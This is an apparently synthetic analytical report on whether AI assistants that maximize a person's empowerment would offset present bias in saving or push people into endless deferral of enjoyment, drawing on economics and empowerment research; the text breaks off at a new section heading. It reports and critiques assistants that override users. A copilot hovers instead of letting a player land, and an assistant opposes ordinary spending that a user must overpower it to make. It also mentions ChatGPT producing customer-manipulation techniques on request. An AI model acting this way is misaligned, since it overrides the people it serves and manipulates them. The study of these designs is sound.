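# Would an AI Assistant That Maximizes a Person's Options Correct Undersaving or Cause Too Much Deferral?

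## Present bias and assistants that maximize a person's options

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to the present over every later date. Economists use it to explain why people put off unpleasant tasks and spend money they had meant to save. Empowerment, in some computer science research, is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Several researchers have proposed AI assistants that would try to raise a person's empowerment instead of guessing what that person wants. Spending money usually narrows the range of things a person can still do, so such an assistant would tend to favor saving. This might usefully offset present bias, or it might lead people to save too much. The outcome depends on how present bias and empowerment work, and both have exact definitions.

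### How present bias undoes a plan to save

The standard account of patience in economics is exponential discounting. Each further period of delay shrinks the value of an enjoyment by the same factor δ, a number at or a little below 1. A person who discounts this way may be impatient, but she is consistent: her ranking of two dates stays the same as they draw near. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), worked with a small change to this account, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had introduced in 1968 to study altruism between generations. Seen from today, a person's welfare is

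U = u(c₁) + β[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …]

Here c₁ is what she consumes now, c₂ is what she consumes next period, and u is the enjoyment she gets from consumption. The new factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, applies the same extra discount to every future period. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. To draw the curve, Laibson used β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 (illustrative values, not estimates), which give a weight of 1 to the present, 0.594 to the next period and 0.588 to the one after. The weight falls by 41 percent at the first step and by 1 percent at each later step.

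That one large step leads people to abandon plans. Suppose a woman has β = 1/2 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Saving $100 next month would reduce her enjoyment by 10 units that month and increase it by 15 units the month after. Today both amounts lie in the future, so β halves both. The net value of saving is −5 + 7.5 = +2.5, and she plans to save. When next month arrives, the loss is in the present and keeps its full weight, while the gain is still in the future and is halved. The net value is now −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, so she spends the money, though her circumstances are the same and she has learned nothing new. More generally, she plans to save whenever δ times the gain exceeds the loss, but she follows through only if βδ times the gain exceeds it.

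She discounts enjoyment and effort according to when she feels them, not when money changes hands. A June bonus that pays for an August trip counts as enjoyment in August.

Her two judgments about saving contradict each other, so calling either one a mistake requires a standard. The usual standard is the long-run criterion, which *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) adopts. It measures her welfare with β set to 1, as though the dates she is ranking were all still in the future. By that standard, saving scores +5.

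### Naive and sophisticated people

The harm the bias does depends partly on whether a person anticipates it. A naive person believes that from tomorrow on she will behave as if β were 1, while a sophisticated person knows that she will be just as biased tomorrow as she is today.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show the difference with an example about films. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units. If β = 1, she writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. If β = 1/2, a naive person compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which she values at only 2.5 today. She goes to the cinema, intending to write the report the next Saturday. She puts it off again on the second Saturday (5 against 4) and the third (8 against 6.5), so she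 writes it on the last Saturday and misses the best film. A sophisticated person foresees that she would put the report off on the third Saturday. On the second, she therefore knows that waiting means missing the film worth 13, which she values at 6.5 that day, so she writes the report then and misses the film worth 5.

Foresight helps her there. It hurts in a companion example, in which the person holds a single free ticket and chooses which of the same four films to see:

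| | Writes the report, missing a film worth | Uses the ticket on a film worth |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | 3 (week 1) | 13 (week 4) |
| Naive (β = 1/2) | 13 (week 4) | 8 (week 3) |
| Sophisticated (β = 1/2) | 5 (week 2) | 3 (week 1) |

With the ticket, the sophisticated person knows that in week three she would choose the film worth 8 rather than wait. In week two, waiting is therefore worth only 4 to her, less than the film on offer, so she would go then. The same reasoning leads her to go in week one, so expecting to be impatient later makes her use the ticket sooner.

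Present bias can also make someone do a chore too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a sophisticated person writes a paper on Friday night, although Saturday would be better by her own long-run standard. She does this because she expects that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. They call this preemptive overcontrol. Any assistant that pushes people toward effort and restraint may therefore be pushing some who already overdo it.

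Only sophisticated people have a reason to want a commitment device, which is a way of restricting their own later choices so that they keep to a plan. Retirement accounts that penalize early withdrawal can serve as one, as can any asset that is slow to sell. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people are partly sophisticated and partly naive, because they do sign up for such restrictions but also keep overestimating their future willpower.

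A very small obstacle can keep a naive household from saving anything. *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-Enrollment Savings Effects* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) models a household that must make a tiny effort to join a workplace pension plan. Because the effort comes now and the reward comes later, a naive household always prefers to enroll a moment later, so it never enrolls and retires with no savings. In the paper's worked example, a household with no present bias (β = 1) that faces the same effort retires with about fourteen years' income saved. The result is theoretical, and the model's assumption that retirement lasts forever inflates that figure. Still, it shows how widely savings can diverge between households that differ only in β and in what they believe about themselves.

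Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, treat present bias as one of several "present-focused preferences", some of which don't lead people to reverse their plans or want commitment. Spending freely is therefore not enough evidence that a person keeps abandoning their plans.

### Empowerment as a count of reachable outcomes

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that any creature or robot might usefully pursue, whatever its needs. Their examples were sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, which they thought all bring more options.

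To make this exact they borrowed from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a signal that it sends into the world, and the state it later perceives as the signal that comes back. Mutual information, written I(A; S), is the number of bits that the later state S carries, on average, about the action A. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions:

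E = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions of A

Engineers know this maximum as the capacity of a channel. (Later authors often let S stand for the state of the world instead of what the agent perceives of it.)

The formula is easiest to understand when actions have certain results. If a person can reliably bring about any one of k different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ k bits. Two outcomes give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and each doubling adds 1 bit. Only distinct results count, so a hundred actions that all lead to the same state give zero. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, calculates empowerment for an agent on an open grid that can stay put or step in four directions. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.3, 3.7 or 5.9 bits, depending on how many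 steps are counted. In a dead end of a maze, where the agent can only stay or go back, its empowerment over one step is 1 bit.

The measure does not depend on what the outcomes are like. Klyubin and colleagues considered this its main advantage, because the same formula then works for any task and any creature. They offered it as a rule for someone who does not know what else to do: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

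### Assistants that empower instead of guessing goals

Most research on assistants instead studies programs that infer a person's goals from her behavior and help her reach them. This approach goes wrong when there are many possible goals, or when the person acts against her own aims. For example, the woman with the $100 plans to save and then makes a purchase, so the program would somehow have to decide whether to serve the plan or the purchase.

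Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, in *AvE*, proposed that the assistant increase the person's ability to control her surroundings instead of inferring what she wants. They tested the idea with human users who shared the controls with the assistant in a simulated remote-piloting task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger problems, including Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Its assistant maximizes "effective empowerment", the information that the person's actions carry about future states, given how she actually behaves rather than how she might behave at best. The assistant adds this quantity up over time, so it has reason to act now to leave the person with more influence later.

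The paper also proves that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level for the (squared) reward that a person achieves on average. This average covers all the goals she might have, spread evenly across every possible state of the world, and the proof assumes that she could eventually reach any of those states. The result is reassuring for someone whose goals really are that open, but it guarantees much less for someone with one particular goal, such as a good dinner tonight.

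### What happens when the options cost money

Suppose a person has W dollars and can buy n kinds of goods, each priced at one dollar. A bundle is any combination of whole units she can afford, and she keeps any money left over. When W is large compared with n, there are about Wⁿ/n! bundles. (Choosing up to W units of each good would give about Wⁿ combinations, but she can afford only about one in n! of them.) If she can have any of these bundles for certain, her empowerment, which measures her options in bits, is the logarithm of their number. This is n·log W minus a constant, so her options in bits grow with the logarithm of her wealth.

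If she has $1,000 and there are ten kinds of goods, buying a $100 dinner and eating it alone lowers her empowerment by about 1.5 bits. If she has $10,000, the loss is about 0.15 bits. The loss shrinks as wealth grows but never reaches zero, and nothing in the formula offsets it, because n·log W does not include the pleasure of the meal. Economists often use logarithmic utility too, but they take the logarithm of what a person consumes, which rises when she eats, rather than of what she still holds.

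Learning a new skill has the opposite effect. If the person with $1,000 takes a course that lets her use an eleventh kind of good, she gains about 6.5 bits, over four times what she lost by buying the dinner. By this measure, the course would be worth taking at any fee up to roughly $340, a third of her money, even if she never wanted to use the skill.

The toy model is crude, and power grows with the logarithm of money in it only because it assumes that money buys units of a fixed list of goods. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which measures power by the goals a person can attain, suggests that power could instead grow in proportion to money if she can pay other people to make independent choices for her. Buying a dinner would then reduce a rich person's power by as many bits as a poor person's, and the case for thrift would not weaken as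 she got richer. In both cases, an assistant that values a person's future options leans toward saving, acquiring and waiting. This report calls that lean accumulation pressure.

This pressure counteracts present bias, but its strength doesn't depend on how strong the bias is. β does not appear in n·log W, so an assistant that maximized this count would push a perfectly patient person just as hard as an impulsive one. Suppose the assistant's influence works like a bonus on saving. The woman with β = 1/2, who faced a cost of 10 and a later benefit of 15, needs a bonus of just over 2.5 to carry out her plan. In another month, the later benefit might be only 8 for the same cost, so by the long-run criterion she should spend the money. Any bonus above 6 would still make her save it. This would be overshoot, meaning pressure that pushes a person past the level of saving or effort that is best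 for her.

People have argued about this mostly in general terms. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an online essay in favor of AI that empowers people, Jacob Cannell accepts that an agent devoted purely to a person's empowerment would always turn down a $100 meal, but he argues that empowerment and a person's own values converge over long horizons. A commenter, building on an objection by Charlie Steiner, expected such a system to want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. The experiments with empowering assistants described above don't show which view is right, because they took place in games and simulations without household budgets. Heitzig and Potham list trials with human subjects among the work still to do.

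The hopeful prediction is that the assistant's pressure to accumulate would offset some of people's present bias, so that they would save and study about as much as they had planned. The rival prediction is that the pressure would continue past that point, and people would always have a reason to put off enjoyment a little longer.

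## The case that pressure to accumulate would correct present bias

No single source makes the full case that an option-maximizing assistant would correct present bias, but four sources together make it more strongly than any does alone. Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that gaining options serves almost any long-term goal, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a theorem that supports part of this claim. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Brave New World?* (2024) that AI could reduce the harm people do to their future selves, although the AI he has in mind would not maximize anyone's options. An older model by the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divides a person into a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer, and it suggests that an option-maximizing assistant would side with the planner.

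### Why long-term plans begin by gaining options

A bookkeeper gets one unit of enjoyment a year from what she earns. She could spend a year on a course, enjoying nothing while it lasts, and then get 1.1 units every year afterwards. For simplicity, both incomes continue indefinitely. If she has no present bias, she gives up 1 unit during the course, and the extra 0.1 a year is worth 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) to her today. That is 0.4 at δ = 0.8, so she should skip the course, but 1.9 at δ = 0.95, so she should take it. She breaks even when δ is about 0.91.

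The course is worth taking whenever δ is above 0.91, whether she cares about travel, string quartets or giving to charity, as long as higher earnings get her proportionately more of whatever she likes. Patient people with quite different goals should therefore make the same first move, the one that widens their options.

Cannell's argument extends this to a person's life as a whole. Suppose that a function V gives the value she places on the state of the world at each date, written V(wₜ), and that she discounts exponentially. Her best plan is the one that makes the discounted total, Σ δᵗV(wₜ), as large as possible. An assistant cannot look for that plan directly, because it does not know V. It can, however, estimate her power in each state, P(wₜ), and look for the plan that makes Σ δᵗP(wₜ) largest. As δ approaches 1, waiting costs her less and any ability she gains pays off for longer, so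 plans for very different V's all come to start with gaining ability. In the limit, planning for her power and planning for her values give roughly the same result:

lim (δ→1) f(Σ δᵗP(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ δᵗV(wₜ))

Here f is the procedure that picks the best course of action for a given total. (Cannell writes β for the ordinary discount factor, which is δ here.) An assistant that pursued P would thus act for her as she would if she were patient enough.

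Cannell bases the formula on theorems about instrumental convergence but does not derive it from them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money, knowledge and safety. He claims the formula holds for a wide class of values but not all, since it fails for someone who wants to die. He also expects plans for different goals to look alike at first and diverge later, which fits saving fairly well. A 30-year-old will need money for almost anything she might want in old age, but once she is 75 and ready to spend it, how to use it depends on what she wants.

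Cannell assumes exponential discounting, so his formula contains δ but no separate discount on everything after the present. His essay is about discount rates in general, but this assumption makes his argument relevant to present bias. The plans that converge are those of a person with β = 1, so the assistant would work toward what the long-run criterion recommends rather than what a present-biased person feels like doing on the day.

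He adds that people discount the future because they cannot foresee or control it, so better-informed people would be more patient. If he is right, an assistant that improved people's foresight would also lower their discount rates. Suppose the bookkeeper's δ of 0.95 reflects a 5 percent chance each year that something will make her new qualification worthless. If an assistant could halve that risk, her δ would rise to 0.975, and the benefit of the course would rise from 1.9 to 3.9 units.

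This is a good reason to expect more saving and study from well-informed people, but it is a weak remedy for present bias. The woman who planned to save $100 and then spent it already had a δ of 1, and better information about the future would not have changed her β. Cannell also accepts that mortality limits how patient it makes sense to be, because a person loses all her power when she dies. He thinks full convergence would require much longer lives, so it can only be partial over an ordinary working life.

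The pressure to accumulate need not discourage all spending, either. Cannell argues that most of what looks like giving up options is an exchange of one kind of option for another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social ties, and a trip in a submarine brings knowledge and a story to tell. He grants exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

An experiment he describes offers some support. Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques built a simulated maze in which an assistant tried to keep as many places as possible within a leader's reach. The leader's reward lay at the end of a tunnel, where it would have few places to go. The assistant blocked the leader from entering the tunnel when it planned only a short way ahead, but when it planned far enough ahead, it moved aside and let the leader's options narrow for a while. The comparison with spending is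 imperfect, because the leader could come back out of the tunnel, while a person can't recover money spent on a holiday.

### A theorem that connects influence with reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* supplies a proof where Cannell has an approximation. Its theorem concerns effective empowerment, the version of the measure that goes by how a person actually behaves. If the assistant's discount factor γ is close enough to 1, then

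√E ≤ (κ/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward (on a scale from 0 to 1), and e is the constant 2.718. The coefficient κ measures how reliably she picks the better of her available actions, and at κ = 0 she chooses at random. (The paper calls this coefficient β, but it is unrelated to present bias.) Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum value for J. If κ = 10 and E = 4, then J is at least 0.54, and if E rises to 9, the minimum rises to 0.82.

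The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, a person's actions are linked to where she ends up only through her goal, so they cannot carry more information about the distant future than they carry about that goal. It then shows that her actions reveal her goal only to the extent that it leads her to prefer some actions to others, which happens only if those actions are worth more to her. A lot of influence over the future therefore requires a lot of reward.

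One of the theorem's two assumptions is that goals are spread evenly over states, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the possible states of the world is equally likely. In a world with three states, someone who cares only about the first is as likely as someone who cares about all three equally. But real goals cluster. For example, far more people want a secure old age than want to be destitute. According to the paper, the argument would need a correction term for other spreads of goals, favoring the states people are more likely to want. An assistant with that correction would no longer ignore what its user's options are like.

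The other assumption is that, from any state, there is a positive chance of reaching every other state under some way of behaving. A game that restarts after every round satisfies this. The proof uses the assumption to conclude that where a person ends up, far enough ahead, does not depend on where she is now or what she does today.

Saving for old age is worthwhile only because what someone does at 30 still makes a difference at 70, and a person of 70 with no savings cannot go back and start again. Some choices also close off others for good. The paper gives the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer places to go on vacation, and it warns that assistants should not hinder people from making such choices.

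A finite life also causes a problem with the horizon. The assistant measures influence over future dates it draws at random, and the average date lies about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If each step is a year and γ = 0.99, that is a century, and for someone with 40 years left, about two-thirds of the dates would fall after her death. With γ = 0.9, nearly all of them would fall within her lifetime, but the theorem holds only for γ "sufficiently large", and 0.9 may not be large enough. So the guarantee is most convincing for choices a person can undo, and much less convincing for spending down a lifetime's savings.

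The paper's experiments in two games, neither of which involved saving, suggest that an assistant can help someone by empowering them, even without knowing their aims. In one cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 points with the empowering assistant, 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that tried to infer what the cook wanted. In a separate grid game, an assistant that looked ahead did far better than one that took the most empowering action at each step.

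Heitzig and Potham criticize the original measure of empowerment because it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They instead calculate the discounted probability that a person attains each goal she might have. If the yearly discount factor is 0.95, a goal she is certain to reach in ten years counts as 0.60. To calculate her power, they square these numbers, add them up over all her possible goals, and take the logarithm. Squaring gives reliable prospects more weight.

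Those probabilities come from a model of how people behave, which can include mistakes such as present bias. Suppose a naive saver wants to buy a house in ten years but would put off saving month after month. Her chance of getting it would be close to zero, so the goal would add almost nothing to her power. If an assistant set up a transfer on payday that she left in place, the goal would count as 0.60. A patient person would have saved anyway, so the same transfer would add little or nothing to her score. By this measure, unlike the simple count of affordable bundles, the assistant would have more reason to push people with more present bias. This conclusion comes from the formulas rather than from a trial with savers, and it depends on the assistant having an accurate model of each person's weaknesses.

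### Choice engines and the costs people impose on their future selves

Economists call the harm that someone does to her own future self an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is harm to other people. When the woman with β = 1/2 spends her $100, the 5 units she loses by the long-run criterion are an internality. Sunstein thinks AI could reduce internalities through "choice engines", which ask a person about her situation and preferences and then recommend an option or a short list, perhaps labeled Good, Better and Best.

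He writes that a present-biased consumer sees the future as "Laterland", a country she is not sure she will ever visit. He says that "AI need not suffer from present bias", though he adds in a note that it might, because language models have shown some human biases. His main example is buying a car. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of how buyers responded when misstated fuel-economy figures were corrected. It found that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. Such buyers would turn down a car that cost $800 more and saved $2,000 in fuel, because they would value the saving at no more than $780. A choice engine could work out the full cost and rank that car first.

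The evidence is mixed, as Sunstein acknowledges. Other studies find that car buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, and in one of them, clear information about fuel economy did not change which cars people chose. Sunstein says present bias "has to be demonstrated, not simply asserted". Even the Gillingham result could be due to inattention or confusion instead of a low β.

Sunstein prefers choice engines to labels and mandates because labels and mandates treat everyone alike. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them. A label could therefore make careful eaters more careful but do little for others except make them feel ashamed. Similarly, if an assistant pressed all its users to save, those who were already thrifty might respond most. Sunstein's remedy is to tailor the advice to each person.

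Sunstein also differs from Cannell here, because a choice engine is meant to serve the user's own judgment and so has no reason to favor options for their own sake. He points out that people with too much patience can miss "a world of good things". He wants an optimal level of patience, which for some users would mean advice to spend. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he says that such interventions should make people better off "as judged by themselves". By 2026 he was describing the target as the choice people would make if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes that phrase and objects that the engine itself would end up deciding what counts as a bias. Sunstein's work therefore supports the claim that AI can counteract present bias, but it does not show that maximizing options is a good way to do it.

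He also attaches conditions. Users must keep a high degree of freedom to reject the advice, although he accepts that large enough harms can justify mandates. He wants lawmakers to adapt consumer protection rules to AI, possibly by limiting hidden fees and banning options that are clearly worse than others on offer. He also wants regulators to check these systems for deception and manipulation. To show why, he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating customers into buying an expensive car, and it produced ten techniques. Similarly, a retirement plan provider could enroll people in a plan that raises their savings but charges high fees. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the call for legal safeguards and says that illiberal AI is already in place.

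### Siding with the planner

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Thaler and Shefrin modeled a person who cannot stick to a plan as a small organization, with a planner and a series of doers who relate to each other like a firm's owner and its managers. The planner cares about the person's whole lifetime. Each doer controls spending for one period and cares only about enjoyment in that period. Left alone, a doer would spend all the money available. The planner can change the doers' incentives, for instance by making overspending feel shameful, or limit what they can do, for instance by having pension contributions deducted from pay.

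The planner resembles a person with β = 1, and each doer resembles a person with β = 0. On the hopeful view, an assistant that values future options would side with the planner. Cannell similarly describes the decision to buy an expensive meal as two groups of neurons bidding against each other, one for immediate pleasure and one for long-term options. An empowering assistant would always support the bid for long-term options.

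The planner may need the help because other software tends to favor the doer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that systems tuned for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. If so, an assistant that favored accumulation would at least counteract the push toward short-term satisfaction.

Commitment devices complicate the argument. A planner often wants to limit her short-run options, for example with a savings account she cannot open for five years. Locking an account can never increase empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, because their measure assumes she makes the best possible use of her actions, and anything she could do with a locked account she could also do with an open one. An assistant using the original measure would therefore advise against every lock, including the ones she asks for. An assistant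 using a measure based on how she actually behaves could approve the lock, since without it she may spend the money before the five years are up. The case for siding with the planner therefore depends on using one of the newer, behavior-based measures.

Studying a skill has the same structure as saving. If the bookkeeper has β = 1/2, she still loses a full unit by taking the course this year, but she values the later benefit at 0.95 rather than 1.9, so she narrowly turns it down. Starting next year appeals to her because, from today's standpoint, the loss counts as 0.48 and the benefit as 0.90. When next year comes, she faces the original choice again. If she is naive about her bias, she can spend her whole career intending to take the course.

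Even a small encouragement, worth just over 0.05 units, would get her to enroll now, and she would gladly sign a binding agreement today to start next year. An empowering assistant would have a strong reason to offer either, because a new skill adds to what she can do.

The hopeful view is more persuasive for skills than for money. Money gives a person options only until she spends it, so an assistant's efforts to protect her options conflict with her enjoying the money. Using a skill doesn't use it up, so once the bookkeeper is qualified, she can enjoy her higher income every year without becoming less qualified. The conflict lasts only while she is studying, because that takes time she could have enjoyed.

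Thaler later worked with Shlomo Benartzi on Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan that fits this picture well. Workers agree in advance to put part of their future pay raises into a retirement account, so the planner makes the decision and no doer has to give up money it already has. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, think that an algorithm could deliver the plan, perhaps better than a human adviser. They also quote the original adviser, whose software usually recommended the highest saving that the rules allowed. He found that the average worker who received that recommendation "shuts down and does nothing", so he capped the suggested increase at 5 percent for anyone unwilling to raise their saving by more.

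### What has to be true for the pressure to help

This view depends on present bias being common. An assistant that pushed everyone toward saving and study would help people who fall short of their own plans, but it would do some harm to the rest. If most people already save what they intend to, the harm could outweigh the benefit, even if some users gained a great deal.

The case also depends on the pressure pushing people in the right direction. Ludwig and colleagues define a person's error as the gap between what she chooses and what she would choose after careful thought with all the available information. They argue that nudging everyone toward saving makes sense only if all, or at least most, people err in the same direction. Their examples of people who might need to save less are someone about to be evicted and someone going without a medical procedure because of its cost. An assistant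 that counts options might get these cases right, because homelessness and illness reduce what a person can do. But counting options gives it no such reason to recommend a holiday to someone who works too hard.

The size of the pressure also has to be about right. If saving brings a person a benefit G next period, a push worth (1 − β)δG exactly offsets her bias, whatever she gives up now to save. That push is half the discounted benefit when β = 1/2, a tenth when β = 0.9, and zero for someone with no present bias. The simple count of affordable bundles doesn't depend on β. To match its pressure to her bias, someone would have to decide how much enjoyment one bit is worth, and the answer would differ between people.

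## The case that it would lead to chronic deferral of enjoyment

Several commenters on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* doubted that the pressure to accumulate would ease once a person had saved enough. An assistant that maximizes only a person's options would have the same reason every day to recommend putting off a pleasure.

### Objections to an assistant that only empowers

Charlie Steiner made the broadest objection, arguing that an AI that aims only to make him powerful would be indifferent to what he wants the power for. It would even oppose his using that power, since doing so can deplete it. He compared changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Water that runs into the neighborhood pond stays close to its source, but many rivers reach the same ocean, and being in the ocean "means forgetting where you started."

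Cannell and Steiner draw opposite conclusions from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. Cannell infers that an assistant need not know a person's goals, while Steiner infers that the goals would stop mattering. Cannell's inference is safer while the person is still saving, and Steiner's worry matters more once she is ready to spend.

Another commenter took Steiner's objection further, arguing that such an AI would favor people who gather resources without spending them, and would also favor their coming to prefer living that way. Cannell says evolution favored fun, curiosity and the wish for status because they tend to increase what an animal can do. The commenter accepted this as history but insisted that people want fun for its own sake, and pursue it long before they could know that it is useful. An AI that valued fun only as a source of options would then aim for something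 different from what people want for themselves.

Another objection came from a commenter who had almost started a research project on human empowerment but held back, partly because people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences even if they lose options. The commenter's examples were tourists who go deep underwater in a submarine and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. The tree is the harder case for an assistant that counts options, because the protest would be weaker if the protester could leave at any moment. Part of the value of marriage likewise comes from settling the choice of partner.

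The commenter JenniferRM raised the most extreme case, a person who decides to die after centuries of full life. Cannell answered that an AI optimizing solely for her empowerment would never favor her giving up. JenniferRM replied that it would also resist much smaller losses, because it would rank anything short of the maximum as worse. By that reasoning, it would resist even a dinner out, because spending the money slightly reduces her future options.

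### How well Cannell's replies hold up

Cannell concedes the point about money, writing that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending." But he argues that empowerment is a proxy for only the long-term part of what a person values, which is why his title includes the word "almost". He would have an AI learn the short-term part directly from people, which he expects to be easier.

The same enjoyment can fall on different sides of this division at different times. Suppose a woman of 40 plans to spend a year traveling when she is 65. At 40, the trip is part of her long-term values, and an assistant that builds up her savings is helping her take it. When she goes to book it, the trip has become an immediate pleasure that will reduce her savings. The assistant now has a reason to recommend going at 66, and a year later it will have a reason to recommend 67. Every enjoyment eventually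 becomes immediate, so an assistant that serves only long-term values supports each one until just before it happens. A naive person with present bias similarly keeps putting off a chore, always meaning to do it next week.

Cannell's claim that much spending converts money into friendship or knowledge is a better answer to the prediction that nobody would ever spend anything, but it justifies spending only to the extent that the spending increases a person's options. In the toy model with ten kinds of goods, spending $100 on an evening out reduces the options of a woman with $1,000 by about 1.5 bits and those of a woman with $10,000 by about 0.15 bits. If the evening adds half a bit for either woman by strengthening a friendship, the assistant would approve it for the richer woman and advise the poorer one to stay at home. It would also prefer dinner with a useful contact to dinner with an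 old friend who can't increase her options.

Steiner made a similar point by comparing Cannell with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed that an AI could arrive at human values by seeking out surprising patterns that it can describe compactly. Music has such patterns, but an AI that searched for as many of them as possible would produce something other than music. Similarly, friendship and status give people more options than loneliness and disgrace do, but a search for the most options would not lead to them.

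Cannell also pointed out that he was writing about AI far more capable than people. Such an AI would do better to create wealth for its user than to press her to create it. He added that people who were no longer biological could have almost any pleasure for free. If pleasures cost nothing, an assistant has no reason to discourage them, and the objection no longer applies. But a wage earner's holidays still cost money. An AI that earned the money for her would remove the pressure to work, but she would still be under pressure not to spend it.

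He also replied that an AI seeking to empower someone would give her power over itself, so she could overrule it. JenniferRM objected that if she had to overpower or bargain with an assistant to get something she might validly want, the design had already failed. The formula supports her objection, because it counts the ability to overrule the assistant as an option but still counts using that ability to buy dinner as a loss.

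### The hovering lander and the blocked hallway

Two small experiments, now several years old, produced assistants that protected options people or programs were trying to use. Du and colleagues worked with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Most people find it extremely difficult. A copilot program shared the controls and could replace the player's command when it rated another command better by a set margin. It could not detect where the flags were and had only the craft's motion and the player's last 20 commands to go on. During training it maximized

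R = R₀ + c × E

R₀ is the ordinary reward for landing, E is the empowerment of the player and copilot together, and c sets how much E counts. Computing E exactly would have taken too long, so the program estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each moment and measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied.

Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. Twenty people then played 50 rounds with a copilot trained at that value and 50 with a copilot trained without E. They landed 33 percent of the time with the empowering copilot and 17 percent with the other. With the empowering copilot, the craft moved more slowly and steadily, which left the players free to steer. Players also rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant after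 the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a craft can no longer go to many places once it lands. The term that doubled the landing rate at another setting could therefore prevent landing altogether. Du and colleagues do not report the value of c at which the hovering began.

Cannell considered this a matter of choosing the right setting, and he thought the game was too short to be much of a guide to real life. Hovering gives the most options only over a short period. If fuel were limited, a crash killed the pilot, and a safe landing led to years of life on the ground, a copilot that maximized options would land.

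He is probably right about that longer game, but only because landing there leads to more options, like the course that would raise the bookkeeper's income. A fine dinner usually doesn't. The limited fuel also has only a weak parallel in saving, because savings don't run out while their owner waits, though inflation can erode them. His reply therefore applies when someone gives up options temporarily to gain more later, but not to pleasures that don't lead to further options.

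The other experiment is the maze that Cannell cites to support his view. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, first trained a leader to walk to an apple at the end of a hallway. They then added a helper, whose reward did not depend on the apple. In one version, the helper's reward increased with the number of cells the leader could reach within n moves. The researchers set this horizon, n, to 1, 3 or 12 and gave the helper a discount factor of 0.1 or 0.7. With the higher discount factor, the helper blocked the hallway at a short horizon and kept clear of it at a longer one, as Cannell reports. For each setting, all ten runs had the same outcome.

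The grid is so small that a horizon of 12 moves is effectively unlimited. The leader could reach any cell from any other, even from the far end of the hallway, so entering the hallway no longer reduced the number of cells within its reach. This probably explains why the longer horizon helped. Money spent on a holiday does not come back, so a longer horizon would instead count the loss over more years.

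Even on the grid, looking further ahead did not reliably help. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method there, with the reverse result. The helper left the hallway open at horizons of 1 and 2 but blocked it at every longer horizon up to 12. In a companion test, where the helper had to hold a door open for the leader, the method succeeded only at horizons from 2 to 5, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's approximate measure included some of the helper's own empowerment.

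Another of their tests did involve consumption, and it favors Cannell. Two simulated consumers each used up two of three kinds of goods, and a helper that did not know their tastes handed out one unit of each kind per round. The consumers' attempts to consume failed 34 percent of the time when the helper gave out goods at random, but only about 8 percent of the time when it maximized their choices, which matched a helper trained on the consumers' own rewards. However, new supplies arrived every round and a consumer could hold only one unit of each kind at a time, so nobody could build up a stock and the test could not have revealed hoarding.

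Later assistants mostly pursue effective empowerment, and some research on them concerns a different side effect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence over the future while increasing its user's.

### Why waiting can always look better

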